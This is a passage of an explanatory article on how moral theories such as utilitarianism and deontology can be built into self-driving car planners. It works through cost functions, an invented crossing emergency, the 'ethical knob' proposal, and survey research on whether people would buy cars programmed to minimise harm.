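# Moral Theories in Self-Driving Cars: Programming Emergency Choices and Predicting Their Consequences

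## What does a self-driving car decide in an emergency, and where does a moral theory come in?

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Most of its decisions are routine, such as how large a gap to leave, when to change lanes and how fast to take a bend. Occasionally the car faces an unavoidable crash, meaning that every course still open to it carries a high probability of collision. For example, a child might run out from between parked vans when the car has too little road left to stop and no empty lane beside it. The software still has to select some combination of steering and braking, and different combinations put different people at risk.

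A human driver in an emergency acts mostly on instinct, while a self-driving car runs software that engineers wrote or trained months earlier, with time to think about it. Because there is time to think, the problem has drawn in philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers. It belongs to machine ethics, the study of whether and how people can build machines that act on moral considerations. Some people in the field doubt that a car needs a moral theory at all. Their dispute is easier to follow if we know fairly exactly what the software does in the last seconds before a crash.

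### From sensors to steering

Geisslinger's (2024) doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the usual steps by which a self-driving car turns sensor data into movement. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw signals. Perception software turns these signals into a model of the surroundings, including road users such as cyclists and lorries, and prediction software forecasts where each will go. The planner is the software that uses these forecasts to compare possible paths for the car and select one. Control software then converts the selected path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. The whole process repeats many times a second, so the planner can soon change the path it selected.

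The planner selects a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. In an emergency, the speed matters as much as the path, since a car can follow the same path while braking fully or not at all.

Sampling is one of several ways to find a good trajectory. Geisslinger uses this method, in which the planner generates many candidates and then evaluates them. The planner starts from a reference path, often the centre line of the lane, and describes any position by its distance along that path and its sideways offset from it. It then combines different target offsets with a range of final speeds, from the lowest to the highest the car can reach. Five offsets and six speeds, for example, give thirty candidates. For each one, a polynomial fills in the motion with as little jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as possible.

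Each candidate reaches 2.0 seconds into the future, which is about 28 metres at 50 km/h. Looking further ahead took more computing time and brought no significant improvement in Geisslinger's preliminary experiments. Forecasts of other people's movements have to cover at least the same two seconds, and the number of seconds they cover is called the prediction horizon.

The planner next calculates the risk that each candidate trajectory poses to each person nearby. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), which introduced this planner, defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given person. Harm ranges from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The probability comes from the forecast, which gives every road user a spread of likely positions instead of a single path.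 Probability and harm both change along a trajectory, so the planner uses their highest product at any moment as the person's risk.

The planner then sorts the candidate trajectories into four levels. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car cannot physically drive. The second contains those that lead to a collision, the third those that exceed a set limit on acceptable risk, and the highest the valid ones. The planner considers only the highest level that contains any trajectories. This leaves it with options in an unavoidable crash, when a planner that discarded every trajectory with a collision would have none.

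What remains gets a score from a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number so that the planner can pick the lowest. Usually it is a weighted sum:

J(u) = w₁J₁(u) + w₂J₂(u) + w₃J₃(u) + …

Here u is the trajectory, each J measures a quantity the engineers want to keep small, and each weight w sets how much that quantity counts. Geisslinger lists a dozen common terms, including jerk, steering rate, energy use, distance from the lane centre and deviation from the desired speed. Another term penalises closeness to obstacles. A planner with only these terms treats a cyclist and a lorry alike, as obstacles at some distance. The Munich planner adds the risk to each person as another term.

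In normal driving, the planner's total cost is the sum of a risk part, a comfort part and a mobility part (mobility meaning progress towards the destination). In an emergency, when no trajectory is valid, the planner drops the comfort and mobility parts and chooses the available trajectory with the lowest risk cost, until a valid one turns up again. This design therefore has no separate crash program for dilemmas. The car's choice in an emergency depends heavily on how the engineers defined the risk cost, and in particular on whose risk it includes.

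This chain is a little out of date as a picture of commercial cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system in its driverless taxis as a learned model whose parts are trained together. One component both predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the same arrangement. Separate onboard software then verifies the trajectories, though Waymo's account does not list what it checks for. Tesla has moved further from hand-written code. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older modular software with a network trained end to end. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that "codifying human values was really difficult".

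The sampling planner is still the better place to start because each of its steps can be inspected. A learned system involves the same trade-offs, but nobody can locate them in a particular line of code.

### Four moral theories and a runaway trolley

Four families of moral theory recur in this field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which holds that the right act produces the greatest total of good minus bad, with everyone's good counting equally.

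Deontology judges a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, such as a duty not to kill. In its most familiar forms, some choices are forbidden no matter how good their effects would be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007).

Contractualism tries to derive morality from the idea of an agreement among everyone morality covers. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an act is wrong if it would break principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject.

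Virtue ethics emphasises moral character over rules and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of helping someone in need. A utilitarian helps because it maximises well-being, a deontologist because a rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because it is charitable or benevolent.

Classic utilitarianism judges an action by its actual consequences, but a car's planner can only forecast them. Any version that engineers can program must therefore use expected harm, the sum of the risks that a trajectory imposes on everyone affected. A choice that is right by this standard can still turn out badly, and a wrong one can turn out well.

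Philosophers often test these theories against the trolley cases, which go back to Philippa Foot in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1985. In the first case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen trapped on the track, and someone can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. A utilitarian would turn it, and many deontologists would allow this because it only redirects an existing threat. In a second case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man in front of it. In a third, a surgeon can save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Both cases still trade one life for five. Consequentialism permits the push and the killing if nothing else is at stake, but the familiar kinds of deontology forbid both.

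In the trolley case there are two options and the deaths are certain, as Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*. A self-driving car's planner instead chooses from a continuous range of trajectories, and none of the outcomes is certain. The planner also has no option of doing nothing, because the software computes every trajectory, including the one straight ahead. Staying in lane is therefore as much an output of the program as swerving, which makes it hard to apply the old distinction between killing someone and letting someone die. Whether the trolley cases can teach engineers anything despite these differences is disputed.

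### Where a theory gets into the software

The most obvious entry point is the choice of terms in the cost function. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives three versions of the risk term for one and the same planner. For each other road user o, the planner computes the risk that o poses to the car, R(car←o), and the risk that the car poses to o, R(o←car). With N other road users, a weight w and a factor γ that discounts risks further in the future, the three costs at each step are:

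- egoistic: (w/N) × the sum of γ·R(car←o)
- collective: (w/2N) × the sum of γ·[R(car←o) + R(o←car)]
- altruistic: (w/N) × the sum of γ·R(o←car)

The formulas are nearly identical and can be programmed without mentioning ethics, and an engineer might pick one for convenience. But their effects differ even in ordinary traffic. Geisslinger describes a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right raises the cyclist's risk, and moving left raises the risk to the car's own passengers, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. An egoistic cost function would push the car towards the cyclist, and an altruistic one towards the lorry.

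The harm scale in the risk term also involves moral judgments. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and gender, ignore property damage, and decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. Most people would easily accept the first two of these judgments.

A planner that counts both total risk and the risk to the worst-off person behaves quite differently depending on which it weights more heavily. In their simulations, Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their ethical principles equal weight, as an example only, and argued that the real values should come from a social consensus. It is also unclear who should be allowed to set the weights. The legal scholar Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues, whose proposal *Autonomous Driving Ethics* discusses, would give passengers an "ethical knob" running from altruist to egoist, with a higher insurance premium for settings that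 favour the passenger. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reply, using game theory, that one mandatory setting would serve everybody better. Sarah Thornton and colleagues (2017), as Geisslinger's thesis reports, draw on virtue ethics to set their model's parameters according to the vehicle's role, since people may accept an ambulance running a red light but not a taxi doing so.

Deontology fits more naturally into hard constraints, which rule out a trajectory whatever its other merits. Planners already have many of these for physical reasons, such as the limit that tyres place on cornering speed. A moral prohibition could take the same form. For instance, a constraint could forbid steering into a bystander whom the car would otherwise have missed, however large the benefit elsewhere in the cost function. But strict rules are rigid, and too many of them can leave a car unable to move. Thornton and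 colleagues used duties for the constraints and consequences for the cost function, and concluded that duties alone were not enough.

Engineers can also build values into the order in which the aims apply. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on any aim can outweigh a loss on another, so a slightly riskier option can win if it saves enough time. In a lexicographic ordering, a lower aim counts only between options that tie on every higher aim, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same. The four levels in the Munich planner work this way, because no score can move a trajectory out of a lower level. A car that put safety strictly first at all times would never leave the kerb, because any movement on a public road carries some avoidable risk. The planner therefore weighs risk against progress while valid trajectories exist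 and considers only risk when there are none.

In learned systems, much of this depends on the training data and the rewards. A network that learns by copying drivers learns their trade-offs as well as their skill, including how much room they leave a cyclist when they are running late. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving and now draws more on its own driverless miles. Its software flags driving that it rates as suboptimal, and the company generates better alternatives as new training examples. The model also practises in simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties. Someone has to decide what counts as suboptimal and how large each penalty should be. These decisions play roughly the same role as the terms and weights in a written cost function, but outsiders cannot read them directly. Some advocates of virtue ethics see an advantage in learning because they think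 engineers cannot program virtues in advance and a machine would have to acquire them through experience.

### One emergency, three options

A single invented case lets readers compare the theories on the same facts. All its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real planner or crash record.

A self-driving car with one passenger approaches a crossing on a green light. A pedestrian steps out against the red, too close for braking alone to avoid a collision. An oncoming car with one driver is in the lane to the left, and a cyclist is riding on the right. The planner has ruled out all but three trajectories. The car can brake in its lane (A), brake and swerve left towards the oncoming car (B), or brake and swerve right towards the cyclist (C). The pedestrian and the cyclist are both vulnerable road users, people without a vehicle body around them.

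| Option | Person at risk | Probability of collision | Harm if it happens | Risk | Expected harm of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | **0.36** |
| B. Brake and swerve left | Passenger | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | **0.15** |
| | Oncoming driver | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | |
| | Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | |
| C. Brake and swerve right | Cyclist | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | **0.13** |
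| | Passenger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | |

Different moral theories, applied to this one table, lead to different choices.

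## What does a car do if it is programmed to minimise expected harm?

A utilitarian planner takes the trajectory with the lowest expected harm. If pᵢ(u) is the probability that trajectory u leads to a collision involving person i, and hᵢ(u) is the harm that collision would do to them, the rule is:

choose the u that minimises H(u) = p₁(u)·h₁(u) + p₂(u)·h₂(u) + … + pₙ(u)·hₙ(u)

In the invented emergency at the crossing, swerving right towards the cyclist (C) has the lowest total expected harm, 0.13, so the car swerves right. This keeps the pedestrian who walked out against the red light safe, but it gives the cyclist, who would have been in no danger if the car had stayed in its lane, a one-in-five chance of a nasty collision.

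The formula doesn't include who caused the emergency or who was safe before the car moved. A utilitarian would defend this on the grounds that an injury is equally bad whoever suffers it. Fault could still matter indirectly. If people learned that cars always swerve for jaywalkers, more of them might step out on red, and a complete forecast of consequences would include the resulting crashes. A planner that looks two seconds ahead can't forecast those crashes, so someone would have to program in an allowance for them beforehand.

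### Whose harm counts, and how much?

Classic utilitarianism counts everyone equally, inside the car and outside it. In practice, the car's planning software can count only the people it detects, and it may be unable to detect whether an oncoming bus carries two people or forty. The number of people at risk can change the car's choice. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) use a case in which swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing whoever is in the car, and going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing whoever is on the road. With one person in each place, an impartial car swerves. With four people in the car and two on the road, swerving would cause an expected 2.0 deaths and going straight 1.8, so it goes straight.

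A car that minimises expected harm needs a common scale for injuries and deaths. For illustration, Contissa and colleagues count the loss of the use of both legs as 0.6 of a death and the loss of one leg as 0.3. If going straight would certainly leave one pedestrian paraplegic, and swerving would certainly make three passers-by lose one leg each, the car goes straight, because the total harm is 0.6 rather than 0.9.

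The choice of harm scale can change what the car does even when the facts of the crash stay the same. If the engineers squared every harm figure in the crossing example, so that severe injuries counted for more relative to light ones, the totals would become 0.144 for A, 0.033 for B and 0.073 for C. The car would now swerve towards the oncoming driver.

A utilitarian also has reason to count years of life, since a child's death usually destroys more future well-being than an old person's. Suppose the cyclist is a child with 70 years ahead and the other three people have 25 years each. Weighting each risk by those years gives 9.0 for A, 3.75 for B and 8.65 for C, so the car again swerves left. Public opinion is an unreliable guide here. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes surveys in which 96% of people would save children over the elderly when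 they had to pick one group. When a later survey included the option of treating both groups alike, 61% preferred it.

### Helmets, passengers and bystanders

The engineer Noah Goodall and the philosopher Patrick Lin have both objected to minimising expected harm, using a case in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. If the expected harm is 0.5 with the helmet and 0.8 without, the car hits the rider with the helmet, who is worse off for having taken care. For the same reason, it would steer towards cars with good crash protection.

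A utilitarian can count the effect on incentives as a consequence, but it is probably too small to justify making the car ignore helmets. Total harm would rise if riders started leaving their helmets at home. However, a helmet helps in every crash, while crashes in which a self-driving car chooses between two riders must be extremely rare, so few people would stop wearing one for this reason. It is still unfair to hit a rider because they are wearing a helmet. Engineers could prevent this by hiding helmets from the planner, so that the car would hit either rider with equal probability, but the average harm would then be 0.65 instead of 0.5. Anyone who accepts that increase for the sake of fairness is no longer minimising expected harm, at least in this case.

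The psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan discuss a related case in a 2016 article, reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. They ask whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle because the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Here too the better-protected person takes the risk, yet many people would find this easier to accept. The trouble in the helmet case may therefore be more that it penalises a precaution than that it favours vulnerable road users.

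A car that minimises expected harm will drive its own passenger into a barrier if that saves enough people outside. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who rejects utilitarian programming because the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. Defenders answer that passengers are pedestrians on other days, when they benefit from other people's cars minimising harm.

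A deeper objection is that the pedestrian's gain does nothing to compensate the cyclist in option C. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, takes this objection from the philosopher John Rawls, who complained that utilitarianism disregards "the distinction between persons". Bracanović also cites the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which found it impermissible to sacrifice one person to save several.

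Utilitarians usually defend minimising expected harm by asking what people would choose before they knew their place in the crash. Contissa and colleagues imagine a car that can go straight, with a 0.9 probability of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 probability of killing each of three passers-by. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four has a 0.225 chance of dying if the car goes straight and 0.45 if it swerves, so it would be sensible to choose going straight, the utilitarian option. This is a good argument, but it depends on people changing places fairly often. Someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a self-driving car takes the cyclist's risks without getting the passenger's benefits.

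Bracanović thinks that even utilitarians should be uneasy about such cars. Most of them would forbid a surgeon to kill one patient to save five, partly because people would be afraid of hospitals if surgeons could do this, and he expects a similar fear of cars that may sacrifice anybody. The comparison seems strained, because he also quotes Peter Singer's remark that people worry less about a kind of killing when it is very rare, and these emergencies should be much rarer than the ordinary crashes that people already tolerate.

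### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 with 1,928 US residents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and paid them 25 cents each.

| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, for 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
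| 3 | 259 | With a family member on board, how likely are you to buy each car (out of 100)? | Median 50 for a car that protects passengers, 19 for one that minimises casualties |
| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points between algorithms | The car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice (out of 100)? | Average agreement was below 50 in every scenario |
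| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such regulation (out of 100)? | Median 21 with it, 59 without |

"The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles" reports that people would like others to drive utilitarian cars but would rather ride in cars that protect their own passengers. Regulation is the usual remedy for a social dilemma, but here it might backfire by putting buyers off. The deaths from slower adoption could then outnumber the lives that the utilitarian setting saves.

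Invented figures show how easily that could happen. Suppose that over some total distance human drivers would cause 100 deaths, self-protective self-driving cars 10, and utilitarian ones 9. If self-protective cars did 74% of the driving and humans did the rest, there would be 33.4 deaths. Utilitarian cars would have to do at least 73.2% of the driving to match that, so if their share were just one percentage point lower than that of the self-protective cars, more people would die. *All things equal* notes that some researchers have drawn the paradoxical conclusion that cars should put their occupants first, because more people would then buy them.

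The argument depends on how far stated intentions predict purchases, and later surveys gave mixed results. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In Britain, 55% thought that all cars should save the most lives, and 46% would choose that setting for themselves, a much smaller gap than the American one. But when the British participants imagined young relatives as frequent passengers, 57% chose a car that saves its occupants. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to save pedestrians.

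Any compulsory setting put buyers off. In Britain, 74% said they were likely to buy a self-driving car before the survey described any crash setting, but only 47% would buy one if every car had to save its occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% even with the popular pedestrian setting. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of settings would sell the most cars. Part of the drop may come from telling participants whom the car would sacrifice, since they had at first read only that engineers would need to program cars for collisions. Still, about 77% of the British participants were willing to buy a car with at least one of the three settings, which gives the researchers' conclusion some support.

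Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, found less support for selfish cars among 460 people in China. While 42% would buy an egoist car and 44% a utilitarian one, 77% would buy a hybrid that protects its passenger first and otherwise saves the larger number of pedestrians. This is odd, because the hybrid does the same as the egoist car whenever the passenger's life is at stake. Perhaps the description influenced participants more than the behaviour did, or perhaps they favoured the hybrid partly because they all saw it last.

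In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik suspected that the American result came from asking people to imagine themselves only as the passenger. They asked 300 people to divide an imaginary £50,000 between a car that swerves to save ten pedestrians and a car that stays on course to save its passenger. Participants who pictured themselves in the car allocated £10,040 less to the swerving car than to the other, while those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians allocated £30,027 more to it. A second experiment with another 300 people produced similar results.

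So the gap between approving of these cars and buying one can disappear, at least in hypothetical choices. It would probably return when people bought real cars. A buyer decides only how her own car behaves, and that car will almost never be the one that endangers her when she is on foot. Asking people to imagine both roles invites them to choose a rule for all cars, which is a different decision from choosing a car to buy.

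All the surveys described so far except Krügel's are about stark sacrifices, whereas a real planner mostly shifts small risks among road users. In a representative German survey, Krügel showed people various traffic situations and asked how the car should drive. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the dilemma may be milder when nobody's death is certain. It may also matter less for driverless taxis, whose passengers don't buy the car and may never ask how it behaves in a crash.

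### One rule for everyone, or a knob for each passenger?

Gogoll and Müller, in *Autonomous cars*, argue that the government should impose one setting, because people who choose for themselves will end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, they all do worse than if they had cooperated.

In their example, three people are travelling in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. The cars meet in an emergency in which the occupants of one car must die. If each car minimises deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If each car instead protects its own occupants, the outcome depends on which car decides, and each is equally likely to do so. One person dies if the pair's car decides and two die if the lone person's car decides, so the average is 1.5 deaths.

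The same case also shows why nobody would cooperate voluntarily. Gogoll and Müller call their driver Johanna, and her chance of dying works out as follows:

| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects their own car |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects her own car | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Whatever the others choose, the selfish setting lowers Johanna's risk by 1/6. Everyone else reasons the same way, so they all choose the selfish setting and face a risk of 1/2, when they could have faced 1/3 by all choosing to minimise harm. If Johanna alone switched back, her risk would rise to 2/3. A compulsory industry standard would keep everyone's risk at 1/3, and Gogoll and Müller summarise that standard as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

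The argument is sound if people do change places. A commuter who always drives alone would die in every such encounter under the mandate, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish, so the mandate isn't in her interest. The argument also depends on people using the cars, which the purchase surveys put in doubt. Bracanović objects that a state which prescribes the right answer in matters of life and death takes a moral decision away from the individual, and that a majority vote would not make the answer right.

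Contissa and colleagues would let the passenger decide, mainly for a legal reason. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a serious danger that they did not create. A driver who stays on course to save her own life may be able to use this defence, but a programmer may not be able to, because the programmer is in no danger. If the passenger sets the ethical knob before the journey, the choice returns to the person whose life is at stake. She could still owe damages. In emergencies that do not threaten her, the knob would have no effect and the car would minimise deaths.

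The knob has a position x between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies the passenger's risk by x and everyone else's by 1 − x. With x at 0.6, a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger by swerving counts as 0.30, and a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian by going straight counts as 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is 0.7 instead, it counts as 0.28, and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

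In the crossing example, the car takes C when x is between 0.375 and 0.96, B when x is lower and A when x is higher. It takes B at low x because a sufficiently altruistic passenger accepts more risk to spare the cyclist, even though total expected harm rises slightly. A strict passenger-first setting, which ignores everyone outside the car, also picks A, because the passenger's risk is 0 in A, 0.01 in C and 0.06 in B. Choosing A over C removes the passenger's 0.01 risk, but it carries a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian and raises total expected harm from 0.13 to 0.36.

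Yet A is only braking in lane, which an onlooker could not tell from ordinary caution. Many people would also prefer it. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produced the most well-being.

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would tolerate the knob's most selfish settings. If a passenger values her life at 99 times anyone else's, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% chance of killing her. They want legislation or the courts to set a limit, and they would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable if the knob allowed illegal settings. They have doubts even about a ratio of 19 to 1. At the crossing, the car chooses A only if the passenger's life is valued at more than 24 times anyone else's, so a limit of 19 to 1 would rule out A.

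## How can duties and prohibitions be programmed?

Someone who dislikes option C at the crossing will probably object that the cyclist had nothing to do with the emergency. The underlying rule is roughly "do not move danger onto someone who was not in danger". J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, takes a similar view in *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI. If another road user runs a red light, he thinks the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, "without dragging anybody else into it".

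At the crossing, this rule selects A, braking in the lane, which puts neither the oncoming driver nor the cyclist at risk. Swerving left would raise the driver's risk to 0.06, and swerving right would raise the cyclist's to 0.12, so the rule excludes both. A deontologist accepts the higher expected harm of braking because the benefit to the pedestrian doesn't justify endangering the cyclist.

### Penalties, constraints and orderings

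The simplest way to program the rule is as a penalty. To each trajectory's total, the planner adds k times the risk that the trajectory creates for people outside the car who would be safe if it braked in its lane. The totals become 0.36 for A, 0.15 + 0.06k for B and 0.13 + 0.12k for C, so A has the lowest total once k is above 3.5. With k at 4, the car brakes in its lane. But a large enough benefit can always outweigh the penalty. If two pedestrians had stepped out together, each facing the same risks as the one, the totals would be 0.72 for A and only 0.42 for B, and the car would swerve towards the oncoming driver.

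Engineers could make k enormous, but this works only up to a point. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) explain in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that when one cost is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the optimisation can become numerically unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. They see a similar difficulty in Pascal's wager, where the stake is so great that it outweighs every other consideration.

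A hard constraint has no price. The planner minimises its cost function as before, but only over trajectories that satisfy:

rᵢ(u) = 0 for every person i outside the car who would be safe if it braked in its lane

Here rᵢ(u) is the risk that trajectory u poses to person i. The number of pedestrians now makes no difference. Sometimes, however, no trajectory satisfies every constraint. The optimisation then has no solution, but a car travelling at 50 km/h still needs a trajectory.

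A duty can instead rank first in a lexicographic ordering. The planner then keeps only the trajectories that break the duty least, so at least one always remains, even when every option breaks it. No fixed penalty can reproduce this in every case. Suppose the lower aim is comfort, with discomfort scored from 0 to 1. If two trajectories differ by 0.001 on the duty, the duty needs a weight of at least 1,000 to guarantee that it decides between them, and a difference of a millionth requires a weight of at least a million. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) combines ranked driving rules in a single function, but the function only approaches the true ordering as a limit.

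### The Stanford controller

Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017) combined constraints with costs in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. Their work belongs to a Stanford project on model predictive control, in which the software repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Pickering and Burnham (2022) report in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* that the Stanford engineers treated path planning, passenger comfort and traffic law as costs. The constraints were obstacle avoidance and the physical limits on how fast the controls can move.

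Gerdes and Thornton argue that drivers already treat traffic law as a cost, for instance when they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. In their simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road. With the lane lines as hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. With softer constraints, the car can pass on the left in an overtaking zone if nobody is coming, or use the shoulder where the other lane is too dangerous. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested such design choices on a real car, at an obstructed lane with a double yellow line.

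In an unavoidable crash, the controller may have no trajectory that satisfies its constraint on collisions. Gerdes and Thornton therefore add a slack variable, s, which measures how far a trajectory breaks the constraint. In its simplest form, the controller then minimises:

J(u) + λs, with λ very large

When some trajectory breaks no constraint, s is zero and the duty holds. When every trajectory breaks at least one, the controller chooses the violation with the smallest penalty, and giving each duty its own λ ranks the duties. This is practical, but the duty turns back into a large penalty in exactly the emergencies that people argue about. Gerdes and Thornton accept this and describe the result as a hybrid of the two theories.

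Their ranking imitates the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. Subject to that, it should not collide with another vehicle, and subject to both, with anything else. They wrote the laws in terms of collisions rather than harm so that the car only has to recognise a cyclist, not forecast her injuries. The car might therefore cause expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury, which they think society might accept.

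At the crossing, a car following the first law chooses B, where the chance of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is only 0.1. But B endangers an oncoming driver who was safe, so two apparent duties conflict: protecting vulnerable road users and not shifting danger onto someone else.

### Which duty comes first?

Engineers at the University of Waterloo in Canada developed a system for unavoidable crashes that also starts with a ranked rule. Symonds (2019) reports that it gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians, then weighs factors such as relative speeds, collision angles and differences in mass. Hong Wang and colleagues (2020) built a model predictive controller on a lexicographic ordering. Such a controller can solve one optimisation for each rank and carry the best result forward as a constraint on the ranks below. A feasible trajectory always remains, because each constraint is already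 known to be satisfied by some trajectory.

The exact wording of the top rule matters a great deal because no lower rule can compensate for it. If the top rule covers only pedestrians, the car at the crossing takes C, where the pedestrian is safe, but if it also covers cyclists, the car takes B.

Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, would let the passenger choose among six ethical settings, which rank the same eight concerns differently. All six rank animals seventh and objects eighth. The table gives the top two concerns for five of the settings, and the option the car would choose at the crossing based on the first.

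| Setting | First concern | Second concern | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Harm as few people as possible | Inflict the least damage on people | C |
| Deontological | Do not harm people outside the car, or children and incapacitated people inside it | Harm as few people as possible | B |
| Kantian | Do not harm people outside the car | Harm as few people as possible | B |
| Altruist | Do not harm people outside the car | Do not harm passengers | B |
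| Egoist | Do not harm passengers | Do not harm people outside the car | A |

The deontological setting singles out children because, unlike healthy adults, they don't knowingly accept the risk of travelling. "People outside the car" means pedestrians and bystanders, since people in other vehicles are covered by a separate, lower-priority concern. Three settings would therefore swerve towards the oncoming driver. Only the egoist setting would do what the rule against redirecting danger requires.

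Whether someone was already in danger may matter legally, though none of the eight concerns covers it. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues report that criminal law could accept a program that protects more people by hitting someone who was going to be harmed anyway, but would not accept one that swerves into an unsuspecting passer-by on the pavement. Their car would also check each manoeuvre against stored legal requirements, so the law could impose this rule whatever setting the passenger chose.

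Under this design, the car would choose the manoeuvre that satisfies the most constraints, so several minor ones could together outweigh the first. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues left simulations for future work.

### A "Kantian" car and an empty lane

Pickering and Burnham simulated a car with a strange duty, which is never to change course. Under their "Deontological (Kant)" algorithm, the car brakes towards a rigid barrier even though it could swerve into a lane with zero to four pedestrians. Injury costs range from 1 at the mildest of five levels to 14,400 at the most severe. For each number of occupants, the researchers ran 15 cases across three speeds. With one person in the car, the costs totalled 1,406 for the Kantian algorithm and 1,096 for a utilitarian one. With two people, they totalled 2,150 and 1,531.

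About three-quarters of this difference comes from the cases with no pedestrians, where the Kantian car hits the barrier even though the other lane is empty. It is hard to think of a moral duty that would require this. On the same figures, a car that swerved only into an empty lane would score about 1,125 with one occupant and 1,720 with two, which is 3% and 12% above the utilitarian totals. So refusing to endanger bystanders makes outcomes only a little worse in this set-up, and most of deontology's apparent disadvantage comes from using a crude version of it.

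More recent deontological planners concentrate on ordinary driving. *Deontological Ethics for Safe and Ethical Algorithms for Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Pickering and D'Souza, 2023) and *Variable Trust Control Setting for Autonomous Vehicle Highway Navigation* (Pickering, Kim and colleagues, 2025) both deal with highways, and the second leaves out unavoidable collisions. Their cars keep acceptable distances from each other using "virtual boundaries" in front and behind. At 70 mph, the outermost boundary is about 96 metres from the car, roughly its stopping distance, and the innermost, which other cars must never enter, is about 24 metres away. A passenger who selects "complete trust" shortens all these distances by a fifth. This is peculiar for a duty, because the boundaries also protect people in other vehicles, who have no say in the setting. *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical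 Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* takes some of its principles from Protestant ethics and emphasises clear rules and predictable movement.

### Every manoeuvre carries some risk

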